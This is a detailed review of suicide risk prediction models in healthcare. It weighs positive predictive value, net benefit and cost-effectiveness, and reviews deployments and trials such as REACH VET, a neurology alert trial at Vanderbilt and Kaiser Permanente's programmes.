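Psychiatrists and psychologists have argued about this since the 1950s. Kessler, Bernecker and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Big Data Analytics in Predicting Suicide*, trace the dispute back to Rosen, who thought an index of suicide risk would have no practical value because nobody could treat its "prodigious number of false positives". Murphy replied in 1972 that the value of such an index depends on what treatment people at increased risk would get. Today's critics and supporters still hold much the same positions.

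### The case against acting on a flag

Spittal and colleagues found a pooled PPV of 17% for self-harm. At that PPV, about five of every six flagged people would get treatment but not go on to harm themselves. That treatment can be intrusive or coercive, because a high-risk label after self-harm often leads to psychiatric admission or close supervision.

Unflagged patients can lose out too, because they include more than half of the people who go on to self-harm or die by suicide. A low score may also reassure a clinician who would otherwise have asked more questions.

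The critics' alternative doesn't require prediction. Clinicians can offer cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), brief contact by phone or post, and safety planning (agreeing in advance what a person will do and whom they will contact in a crisis) without first sorting patients by risk, and all three can reduce repeat self-harm. Spittal and colleagues want everyone treated in hospital for self-harm to get an assessment of their needs, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and effective aftercare. Nielssen and colleagues similarly argue that mental health services should define an adequate standard of care and try to provide it to every patient.

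Spittal and colleagues also worry that risk assessment distracts staff from basic care, such as seeing people promptly when they come to an emergency department after self-harm. In the UK and Australia, patients have complained of impersonal tick-box assessments, and some clinicians and services have been preoccupied with avoiding blame. Spittal and colleagues suggest instead using machine learning to identify each patient's modifiable risk factors, which may be easier because many of these are more common than suicide or self-harm.

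### The case for judging a flag by what happens next

Supporters of the models reply that whether a PPV is too low depends on what the model is used for. Simon, Shortreed and Coley (2019) made this objection in a letter, *Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models*. Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that the same model may be worth using to target one intervention but not another. A low PPV may not matter much if being flagged does no harm and the intervention has other benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths.

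Doctors already accept low PPVs in other areas of medicine. Whiting and Fazel point out that clinical guidelines suggest considering statins when a person's ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event reaches 7.5%. Of 100 people at that risk, more than 90 would not have an event in those ten years even without the drug. A treatment can therefore be worthwhile even when most of the people who get it don't need it, but the comparison is weaker for psychiatric admission, which is far more disruptive than a daily tablet.

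Kessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to suicides among psychiatric inpatients, for which one meta-analysis implied a PPV of about 0.4%. They ask whether extra intrusion for 250 patients might be justified if it saved one life. Saving one life per 250 patients would require the treatment to prevent every suicide among those flagged. If it prevented one in five, 1,250 patients would have to be treated to save one life (own calculation).

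They also argue that many false positives are patients at high risk of related outcomes, such as non-fatal attempts, serious injuries recorded as accidents, and psychiatric admission. In recent studies, this was true of up to a third of the flagged patients who did not die by suicide. An intervention that also prevented some of these outcomes would be worth more than the PPV for suicide suggests.

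Whiting and Fazel defend models by arguing that care is already rationed. Someone has to decide, for example, which patients with severe depression a family doctor should refer to a specialist, and that decision involves a judgement about risk whether or not a model informs it. They think it isn't currently feasible to offer psychological treatment to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm.

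Not all supporters think today's models are good enough. According to *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a critical review, existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good. The review nevertheless recommends judging future tools by net benefit for specific clinical decisions instead of by sensitivity or PPV.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false positives on a single scale. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain it with prostate biopsies. A urologist who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so net benefit subtracts a ninth of a cancer found for each unnecessary biopsy. This urologist should be willing to biopsy any man whose risk is at least 10%, the threshold probability.

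The general formula for a group of *N* patients is:

net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the threshold probability, the risk at which the expected good of acting equals the expected harm. At that risk, a clinician has no preference between acting and not acting. If acting when needed does good *G* and acting needlessly does harm *H*, then *p* × *G* = (1 − *p*) × *H*. The weight *p* / (1 − *p*) therefore equals *H* / *G*.

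Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, since it produces no true or false positives. Acting on a flag is therefore better than doing nothing if there are more than *p* / (1 − *p*) true positives for every false positive. The ratio of true to false positives is PPV / (1 − PPV), so acting is better when the PPV is higher than the threshold probability. A PPV of 5% is high enough for an action worth taking at a risk of 2%, but too low for one worth taking only at 10% or more.

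The table applies the formula to Simon and colleagues' 2018 model for suicide attempts after mental health visits. Flagging the top 5% of visits produces 270 true positives and 4,730 false positives per 100,000 visits, a PPV of 5.4%. The net benefits are in true positives per 100,000 visits (own calculations).

| Threshold probability | False positives accepted per true positive | Net benefit of acting on flagged visits | Net benefit of acting on every visit |
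|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 261 | 421 |
| 1% | 99 | 222 | −384 |
| 2% | 49 | 173 | −1,408 |
| 5% | 19 | 21 | −4,611 |
| 10% | 9 | −256 | −10,422 |

At a threshold probability of 2%, acting on the flags is as good as correctly identifying 173 visits with no false positives. At 10%, it is worse than doing nothing.

The model can still be useful at a threshold probability of 10%. The highest-scoring 0.5% of visits had an observed attempt rate of 12.7%, and acting on only those visits would have a net benefit of about 15 (own calculation). Vickers and colleagues recommend using the threshold probability as the model's cut-off, so that everyone above it is worth treating. Flagging a fixed share, such as the top 5%, can include many people whose risk is below the threshold. At a threshold probability of 5%, for example, flagging the top 1% of visits would have a net benefit of about 57, compared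 with 21 for the top 5% (own calculation), because the average risk in the other 4% was only about 4.2%.

A useful model also has to be better than acting on everyone, which it is only if the patients it doesn't flag have a risk below the threshold probability. In this example, an attempt follows 350 of the 95,000 unflagged visits, or 0.37%. The model therefore helps with actions whose threshold is between 0.37% and 5.4%. If the threshold is lower, everyone should get the action. For deaths by suicide after the same kind of visit, the range is roughly 0.015% to 0.26% (own calculations).

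Researchers often use a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* plots one for a model that predicts self-harm or suicide within 30 days among people prescribed opioid agonist treatment, such as methadone. The model's net benefit was about the same as that of screening everyone at threshold probabilities up to 0.06%, and higher above that. A clinician willing to screen more than about 1,700 people to reach one who will self-harm or die by suicide (own calculation) would therefore do about as well by screening everyone.

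The threshold probability is hard to choose. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), by Vickers and colleagues, explains how it depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug does more good than harm only for people whose risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold probability would be 5%. A PPV that is high enough for an effective treatment can therefore be too low for a less effective one.

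### What PPV would make treatment cost-effective?

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimated such thresholds in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* by simulating the lifetimes of US adults who had a primary care doctor. In the simulation, each person flagged by a model had a short extra appointment costing $76 and was then offered one of two interventions. The researchers considered a programme cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is.

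| | Safety planning and phone calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths by suicide | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| PPV needed for attempts if treatment is half as effective | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| PPV needed for deaths if treatment is half as effective | 0.14% | 0.3% |

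The PPVs needed for deaths are about a twelfth to an eleventh of those for attempts because Ross and colleagues assumed that 8.8% of attempts are fatal. The PPVs needed hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the suicide risk of the whole population. This fits the net benefit formula, in which the PPV an action needs doesn't depend on the base rate. Halving the risk did raise the sensitivity needed for the phone calls, from 17% to 34%.

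Simon and colleagues' models for suicide attempts meet these standards, with PPVs of 5.4% after mental health visits and 2.5% after primary care visits. Their model for suicide deaths after mental health visits, with a PPV of 0.26%, also meets the standards for both interventions. The comparison probably understates the models' performance, because these PPVs cover only 90 days and the requirements cover a year. But the model for deaths would no longer meet the standard for CBT if the therapy were half as effective as Ross and colleagues assumed.

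At the 0.8% PPV threshold, staff would still have to offer safety planning and calls to about 750 flagged people to prevent one attempt, and to about 8,500 to prevent one death. For CBT at a PPV of 1.7%, the numbers are about 130 and 1,400 (own calculations). These programmes count as cost-effective because preventing a suicide saves so many years of life.

Ross and colleagues note that doctors offer other preventive treatments at similar levels of risk. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to people with atrial fibrillation when their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%, and endocrine therapy to women whose annual risk of breast cancer exceeds 0.3%.

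### How solid are the assumptions about treatment?

The thresholds depend heavily on how well the interventions work. The 17% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 29% and comes from a meta-analysis of nine trials, most of which tested follow-up by post or phone. If the true reduction were 3%, the PPV threshold for attempts would rise from 0.8% to about 4.5% (own calculation). Simon and colleagues' model for mental health visits would still meet this threshold, but their model for primary care would not.

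The 53% reduction for CBT comes from ten trials and falls to 39% without one outlying study. Ross and colleagues applied the same percentage reductions to people at every level of risk. They also assumed that the benefit lasts 12 months, which they considered cautious because it may last longer. Their estimates of deaths prevented are less direct, because the meta-analyses measured attempts and they had to assume that preventing a share of attempts prevents the same share of deaths.

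Most people in the trials had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that there was no evidence yet on people whom a health system had identified from their records and contacted first, although a trial was under way. Such people may respond differently. The simulation assumed that 99% would accept the calls and 90% the CBT, as in trials with military personnel who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. If only half accepted, the PPV needed for calls would be about 1.2%. The PPV needed for CBT would barely change, because people who refuse CBT don't add to its cost.

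The simulation also left out staff training, the cost of building a model into clinical routines and any harm from being labelled high risk. A model can therefore meet the threshold and still not be worth using. Ross and colleagues concluded that their results support pilot studies but do not yet justify introducing any particular model on a large scale.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a similar analysis of OxMIS, the model for people with severe mental illness. It found that using OxMIS in specialist mental health care in England, and giving extra care to patients whose risk was above 1%, would save money and slightly improve health. In the studies described earlier, only about 2% of people above that threshold died by suicide within a year.

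### Spittal and colleagues' reply

Spittal and colleagues accept that prediction might be cost-effective under these conditions, but object that it would miss most people who will attempt or die by suicide, many of whom could have benefited from the same treatment.

The effect on a population could be small. In Ross and colleagues' results, a model with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95% would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 deaths per 100,000 people per year with safety planning and calls, or to 13.8 with CBT. That would prevent about 3% or 10% of suicides (own calculation).

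Leaving some patients unflagged doesn't make the programme a mistake if nobody would otherwise get the intervention. Unflagged patients lose nothing when a model is used to add care. They are worse off if the service would otherwise have treated them, or if staff do less for them because of a low score. The objection is therefore strongest where the service could realistically offer care to everyone.

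One such group is people treated in hospital for self-harm, about 16% of whom return after another episode within a year. Spittal and colleagues found a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95% for self-harm. A model with those values would have a PPV of about 64% in this group, but the patients it didn't flag would still have a risk of nearly 10% (own calculations). Any aftercare worth offering at a 10% risk should therefore go to the whole group. Ross and colleagues estimated that CBT is worth offering at a far lower risk, although their estimate was for suicide attempts.

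A service may not have enough therapists for everyone. Of 1,000 such patients, the model would flag about 116, and 74 of them would harm themselves again. If the clinic gave 116 places to patients chosen at random, about 18 would go to people who would harm themselves again (own calculations). The model's advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because models rank patients less accurately within a high-risk group. Still, if the therapy works equally well at all levels of risk, allocating places by risk should prevent more self-harm than allocating them at random.

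Assessing everyone properly is also difficult. Kessler and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians do detailed suicide risk evaluations for only slightly more than half of psychiatric inpatients and emergency patients in crisis, even where policy requires it. They suggest using models to identify people whose risk is low enough to skip a detailed evaluation, which would give clinicians more time for the rest.

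*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that the 40% of veterans with the lowest scores accounted for between 0% and 9.7% of the suicides after discharge, depending on the prediction window. Even at the upper figure, their risk was about a quarter of the average (own calculation). Leaving them out of a labour-intensive programme might be reasonable, but a service that gave them no follow-up could miss nearly one suicide in ten.

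### From a question to involuntary admission

The least harmful response to a flag is to ask the patient about suicidal thoughts. A clinician who thinks it worth asking 500 patients to reach one who will attempt suicide is using a threshold probability of 0.2%. At that threshold, the table above shows that asking at every visit in mental health clinics has a higher net benefit than asking only at flagged visits (421 against 261). In primary care, where attempts are less common, asking only at flagged visits has the higher net benefit, at 115 per 100,000 visits compared with 60 for asking at every visit (own calculations). A model may therefore be more useful for deciding whom to ask in primary care than in mental health clinics, even though its PPV is lower in primary care.

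Safety planning and phone calls take more time but do little harm. If calling a patient did a thousandth as much harm as a suicide attempt and the calls prevented 17% of attempts, Vickers and colleagues' method would give a threshold probability of about 0.6%, close to Ross and colleagues' 0.8%. The positive predictive values of the models for attempts are well above both thresholds.

Involuntary admission is very different because it takes away a person's liberty and can disrupt their work, family life and trust in services. If it did a patient a twentieth as much harm as a suicide attempt and prevented a quarter of attempts, the threshold probability would be 20%. If it prevented half of attempts, the threshold would be 10%. These figures are invented, and we don't know how many attempts admission prevents. But even among the 0.5% of mental health visits with the highest scores, 87% were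 not followed by an attempt within 90 days. If clinicians admitted 1,000 patients with scores in the top 5% from a model that predicts suicide deaths, about 997 of them would not have died by suicide within 90 days anyway (own calculation).

A flag from one of these models therefore can't justify detaining someone. It could reasonably prompt a clinician to assess the patient, and the decision to admit would then depend on what the clinician found.

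### What guidelines advise

The bodies that write guidelines are concerned with different actions and different patients, which partly explains why their advice differs.

In England, NICE's 2022 guideline on self-harm advises against using risk tools for prediction. It recommends that a mental health professional instead carry out a psychosocial assessment after every episode of self-harm, to build a therapeutic relationship, reach a shared understanding of why the person harmed themselves and make sure they are offered the care they need. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that clinicians in Australia and New Zealand have received similar advice about prediction. It adds that clinicians in England are still expected to include a "risk formulation" in the treatment plan. This formulation covers the person's history, strengths, limitations and current state, and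 traditional risk tools include much of the same information. The paper suggests that this ambiguity may be one reason why such assessments remain common.

In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to recommend for or against screening the general population for suicide risk, although it did recommend screening all adults for depression (*Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* summarises both positions). The Joint Commission advises asking all behavioural health patients over 12 about suicidal ideation, which is consistent with the calculation above, in which it was worth asking every mental health patient a low-cost question.

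Supporters of models object that the evidence behind NICE's rule is thin or out of date. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say guidelines should be based on newer, higher-quality studies. Their article doesn't assess the studies NICE used, but the dates support part of their objection. OxSATS and the Finnish test of OxMIS came out in 2023, after the guideline. Much of the earlier evidence was about risk scales, some of which weren't designed to predict suicide. Kessler and colleagues also knew of no experiment testing whether clinicians' own evaluations detect more suicidal patients than structured tools do.

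Spittal and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2025 and still saw no compelling reason to change the guidelines. Their conclusion seems sound for the patients NICE had in mind. People who have just harmed themselves have a high enough risk that a model can't identify a large group who don't need aftercare, and better evidence about its AUC or calibration wouldn't change that. The rule is a weaker guide for outpatients who haven't recently harmed themselves, because without a model they often wouldn't be assessed at all.

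## What has happened when health systems used these models?

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) was the first US health system to build a validated suicide risk model into routine care. Its REACH VET programme has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Other health systems have since started using models in their clinics, usually to prompt clinicians to ask flagged patients about suicidal thoughts. Researchers know much more about whether clinicians respond to flags than about whether the flags help patients.

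### From a monthly list to a phone call

Each month, REACH VET scores everyone who has had VHA care in the past two years and gives each of 141 facilities a list of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. Because each facility has its own cut-off, a veteran listed at one facility can have a lower score than an unlisted veteran at another. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied the 40,816 veterans who were added to the lists between March 2017 and December 2018. These veterans were 50 years old on average, and 93% were men.

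A coordinator at each facility opens the list and finds a clinician who treats each veteran on it. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, considers changes such as a safety plan or more frequent contact, then gets in touch. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes these conversations as unscripted. The clinician tells the veteran about the elevated risk, offers help and asks what would be useful.

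Staff took several years to carry out these steps consistently. A slide presentation by McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, gives the figures.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
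| Attempted contacts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

Clinicians reached about 32% of listed veterans in the first of these months, 61% in the second and 88% in the third (own calculation). Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to engage veterans who didn't respond. Very few flags are true positives for death. Harris and colleagues counted three or four a month across the whole VHA.

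### Fewer recorded attempts, but no detectable change in deaths

A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's benefit. Many veterans join the list soon after a suicide attempt, and most of them don't make another in the next six months. Attempts would therefore fall after veterans joined the list even if staff did nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

To allow for this, McCarthy and colleagues scored patients from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and found 36,604 who would have been on the lists. They also included veterans just below the cut-off (the next 0.2% of scores) in both periods, in case attempts were changing across the VHA for other reasons. For each group they compared the share with a recorded attempt in the six months before listing with the share in the six months after.

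| Change in share with a recorded attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The share of listed veterans with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points, but it would have fallen by 7 points without any programme. Of the remaining 3 points, 1 also appeared among veterans just below the cut-off. That leaves 2 points, or one fewer veteran with a recorded attempt for every 50 on the list (own calculation).

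McCarthy and colleagues emphasise a reduction of 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6) after adjusting for age and sex. But the groups differed only slightly in age and sex, so it is hard to see why the adjustment should more than double the estimate, which makes the unadjusted 2-point figure safer.

Recording practices could bias the estimate either way. If staff recorded attempts more completely for veterans on the list, the estimate would understate the benefit, as McCarthy and colleagues point out. But if staff recorded attempts more completely in 2017 than in 2014, more veterans would have joined the list with an attempt on record, and the later fall in recorded attempts would look larger even if the programme had no effect.

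Among veterans with no safety plan in the past two years, 16.8% of those on the list received one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the programme. The researchers also estimated about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 listed veterans, but found no detectable change in the number of outpatient mental health visits.

The suicide rate did not fall. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 listed veterans (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) before the programme. A programme that prevented a tenth of suicides would have saved about nine lives in a group of that size (own calculation), too few to distinguish from chance. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 430,598 observations to detect such an effect, and they had about 146,000.

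Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, repeated the analysis with 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. The hazard ratio for suicide, which compares death rates with and without the programme, was 1.25 at 12 months and 0.92 at 24 months. The 24-month confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the programme might have prevented almost a third of suicides or none. Detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, or about 30 years of data at the rate these researchers accumulated observations (own calculation).

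Suicide is rare, which keeps the PPV low and also makes it very hard to find out whether acting on the flags saves lives. Charles Worthington, the VA's chief technology officer, told Congress that the programme was reducing suicide attempts. The evidence gives that claim tentative support, because the VA did not assign veterans to the programme at random.

Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may affect attempts and deaths differently because people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men and have more physical illness than people who survive an attempt. The programme may work less well for people with these characteristics.

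Even a very effective programme would have a small effect on the total number of suicides. Ronald Kessler, who helped develop the model, told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk account for 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. He thinks applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many people who die by suicide for the same money and effort. About half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received no VA health care or benefits services, so no model based on VA records could have flagged most of them.

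### A new version after criticism over women

In 2024, the charity Disabled American Veterans and the news organisation The Fuller Project criticised how the VA's model treated women. The model gave extra weight to being a divorced or widowed man, with no equivalent for women, and it left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. A VA official replied in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that being male does raise a veteran's score, but that the model prioritises only those at highest risk.

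The critics and the VA could both be right. Men die by suicide more often than women, so an accurate model with the same cut-off for everyone will flag fewer women. But one in three women veterans has told a VA clinician about military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men, and a model without that information may be poor at identifying women at high risk. The VA model's weights also dated from 2017, before the age-adjusted suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% among men.

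In June 2025, the VHA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0, which includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model built from the records of more than 7 million veterans, with 650 predictors instead of 61. The paper reports that the model identified cases better and performed equitably across demographic groups.

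The new model may rank veterans better, but if the programme still lists only the top 0.1%, its PPV for death within a month can't be much higher than the 3% ceiling calculated earlier. The findings on attempts and deaths apply to the old model.

### Accuracy in different groups of patients

Similar doubts apply to other models, because a model can be accurate overall and still rank one group of patients badly. Developers may have little data on that group. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested models from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and the Mental Health Research Network, the group of health systems behind Simon and colleagues' models, on 331,588 visits to an American Indian health service. Vanderbilt's validation sample had listed no American Indian patients, and American Indian patients made only 1.1% of the visits in the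 network's primary care sample. In the figures Spittal and colleagues took from this study, flagged patients were only slightly more likely to harm themselves than patients overall.

The rarity of suicide attempts also makes unfairness hard to measure. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, PPV and sensitivity were lower for Black patients than for white patients, and were zero in some tests. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, and the mental health data included 12. A model with a true sensitivity of 50% could easily flag anywhere from three to nine of those 12 patients, which would put its measured sensitivity between 25% and 75% (own calculation). The result is a reason to collect more data, but it can't show how large the disparity is.

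The same study used the four-fifths rule, which requires the share of patients flagged in one group to be at least 80% of the share in another. Most of its models failed. The rule is a poor fit for suicide risk because even a perfectly accurate model would flag different shares of groups with different attempt rates. Comparing sensitivity and calibration within each group is more informative.

### Pop-ups and icons in neurology clinics

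Randomised trials can avoid many of the problems in the REACH VET evaluation. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports one conducted at Vanderbilt in clinics for movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive neurology. These clinics did not routinely screen everyone for suicide risk, although some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise that risk.

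When a patient checked in, a model calculated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics. It put the risk at 2% or more for 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients. The software then randomly chose how to tell the clinician. In one arm, an alert window interrupted the clinician's work. In the other, a line in the patient's summary panel read "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over it to see more.

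| | Pop-up alert | Passive icon |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up was clearly better than the icon at prompting decisions to screen, but clinicians documented no assessment after about half of those decisions. A year earlier, without any alert, clinicians had documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The rate with the icon was no higher than that, while the rate with the pop-up was nearly three times as high. This comparison isn't randomised, because the trial had no arm without an alert.

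### Nineteen expected attempts, none on record

Nobody in either arm had a recorded suicide attempt, suicidal ideation, psychiatric admission or emergency visit for mental illness in the 30 days after a flagged visit. The trial was too small to compare attempts between arms, but its data can still be used to check the model's probabilities.

If each of the 561 patients had a risk of exactly 2%, the lowest that triggered an alert, we would expect about 11 attempts. The average predicted risk was higher, at 3.4% in the pop-up arm and 3.3% in the icon arm, which implies about 19 attempts. Even at 2%, the chance of seeing none is about one in 80,000 (own calculations).

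One explanation is miscalibration, since the model the researchers used had extremely poor calibration in earlier validations. Walsh and colleagues, who tested it on live records in 2021, had already concluded that hospitals would need to recalibrate it before using it in new settings.

Attempt rates elsewhere also suggest that the predictions were too high. If the predictions were right, attempts after the 596 flagged visits would bring the rate across all 7,732 neurology visits to about 0.26% (own calculation), even if no attempt followed any other visit. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed and colleagues found a 30-day rate of 0.15% after general medical visits and 0.27% after mental health visits. The neurology rate would therefore have been almost as high as the mental health rate.

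The other explanation is missed outcomes. The researchers looked for attempts in Vanderbilt's own records, so they could have missed patients who went to another hospital or never sought treatment. Records can miss deaths too. According to McCarthy's presentation, reports from VA facilities identify only about one in three suicides among their patients.

But missed outcomes are unlikely to account for the whole gap. If the model were calibrated and the records captured only a third of attempts, they should still contain about six, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 500 (own calculation). The absence of recorded ideation is weaker evidence, because clinicians documented an assessment at only 74 of the 596 visits, and suicidal thoughts rarely get into the notes unless someone asks about them.

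Successful prevention is a less likely explanation, because clinicians chose to screen at only 4% of visits in the icon arm and that arm also had no recorded attempts.

With no recorded attempts among 561 patients, the flag's true PPV within 30 days was probably below about 0.5% (own calculation), a quarter of the 2% threshold. By the net benefit reasoning described earlier, that might still justify a brief question, but a clinician who takes "2%" literally would overestimate the danger. If the model ranks neurology patients well, the hospital can keep the alert and correct the risk estimate.

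### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many alerts tend to begin dismissing them, which is known as alert fatigue. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians therefore prefer passive prompts, even though they know these are easier to overlook. Using a model limited the burden on clinicians, because only 8% of visits qualified for an alert.

The 71 clinicians in the trial saw an average of four pop-ups in six months (own calculation), so the 42% response is weak evidence of how they would behave after hundreds. In most of the 40 comments typed into the system, clinicians recorded whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. In four, they called the alert inappropriate for the patient.

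A low PPV may make alert fatigue worse over time, because people find it hard to keep taking a warning seriously when their own experience almost never confirms it. If every flagged visit had produced a pop-up, each clinician would have seen about 17 a year. Even if 0.5% of those alerts were followed by a recorded attempt, a clinician would see this happen only about once in 12 years (own calculation).

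### First visits at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has about 4.6 million members, uses a version of Simon and colleagues' model at a patient's first mental health appointment. In *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care*, Hsin, Papini and colleagues explain that more than 70% of patients who drop out of treatment do so after the first or second visit, so a risk missed then may remain undetected. They found that the model was reasonably accurate for patients starting care and similarly accurate across racial and ethnic groups.

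The clinic already had an alert for patients who reported suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Now either that alert or the model's flag can prompt a clinician to assess the patient's suicide risk at the visit. If a flagged patient doesn't attend, staff try twice to reach them. The clinician still decides what happens next. This arrangement catches more people than the two-stage screening described earlier, in which a patient counts as high risk only if both tests are positive, but it also produces more false positives.

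Before introducing the model, the researchers interviewed 15 patients who had recently reported suicidal thoughts. All saw value in the model, and one hoped it would help clinicians "not miss the silent kids". The patients wanted choices about treatment and clinicians who would look beyond the records to their circumstances and goals.

The researchers also asked 11 clinician managers about the downsides of offering help to someone who had no intention of self-harm. Every manager mentioned damage to the relationship with the patient, especially if the offer didn't match what the patient had come for. Some thought that an app could bring up thoughts of self-harm without enough support, or that frequent phone calls could stop a patient from learning to tolerate distress. The managers thought an outpatient visit had the smallest downsides.

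Calculations that count only staff time leave out these harms. The harms also depend on how the clinician handles the flag, so the same PPV could be acceptable in one clinic and harmful in another. Kaiser's leaders set the threshold by estimating the workload and reading the records of the additional patients a lower threshold would flag. This method is practical, but a clinic with fewer staff would end up accepting a higher risk among the patients it doesn't flag.

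The model scored 56,124 appointments between October 2023 and April 2024. Hsin and colleagues reported that managers understood the score's purpose and that case reviews were consistent with clinical judgement, but left the effects on care and suicidal behaviour to future work.

Kaiser Permanente Washington is trying a model in primary care, where flags may add more because clinicians ask fewer patients about suicide. According to the trial registration republished by Syfrah (2025), a high score has prompted staff since October 2025 to ask the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts. If the answer suggests risk, the patient completes a short version of the Columbia scale and may then make a safety plan with a member of the primary care team. The researchers plan to include 500,000 patients and to compare safety planning before and after the launch. They aren't using suicide attempts as an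 outcome, so the pilot can show whether the flags change care but not whether they prevent attempts.

### What if the help itself does not work?

All these programmes are based on the assumption that flagged patients will benefit from what staff offer. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial tested that assumption directly in patients identified by a questionnaire instead of a model. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* summarises the results for 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9.

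Simon and colleagues randomly assigned patients to three groups before asking whether they wanted to take part, to measure the effect of offering a programme to everyone flagged. One group continued with usual care and had no contact with the researchers. Another was offered care management, in which staff assessed risk and helped patients keep up with follow-up care. The third was offered online training, with reminders from a coach, in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions. Staff delivered both programmes mostly through secure messages.

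Fatal or nonfatal self-harm occurred in 3.1% of the usual care group, 3.3% of the care management group and 3.9% of the skills training group. Care management made no detectable difference. The increase with skills training was statistically significant, at about one more person harming themselves for every 125 offered the training (own calculation).

Patients who joined a programme but left within three months had the highest risk, and those who actively declined to join had the lowest. This doesn't show that leaving early caused harm, because patients chose whether to join and stay, and those in the most distress may have been more likely to start and then stop.

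The usual care group's rate of 3.1% is well above the 0.8% PPV at which Ross and colleagues estimated that safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective. But their estimate assumed a 17% reduction in attempts, which would have lowered 3.1% to about 2.6% (own calculation). An intervention that prevents no attempts isn't justified at any PPV. The trial tested only two light, mostly online programmes, so it doesn't rule out benefits from a call by a clinician who knows the patient, as in REACH VET. But it is a strong reason not to assume that treatments tested on people who sought help will work equally well for people whom a health system contacts first.

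### The trial of the model itself

A larger trial could show whether adding a model to care reduces suicide attempts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to introduce Simon and colleagues' model in more than 50 mental health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. The trial was expected to include about 395,000 patients and more than a million visits.

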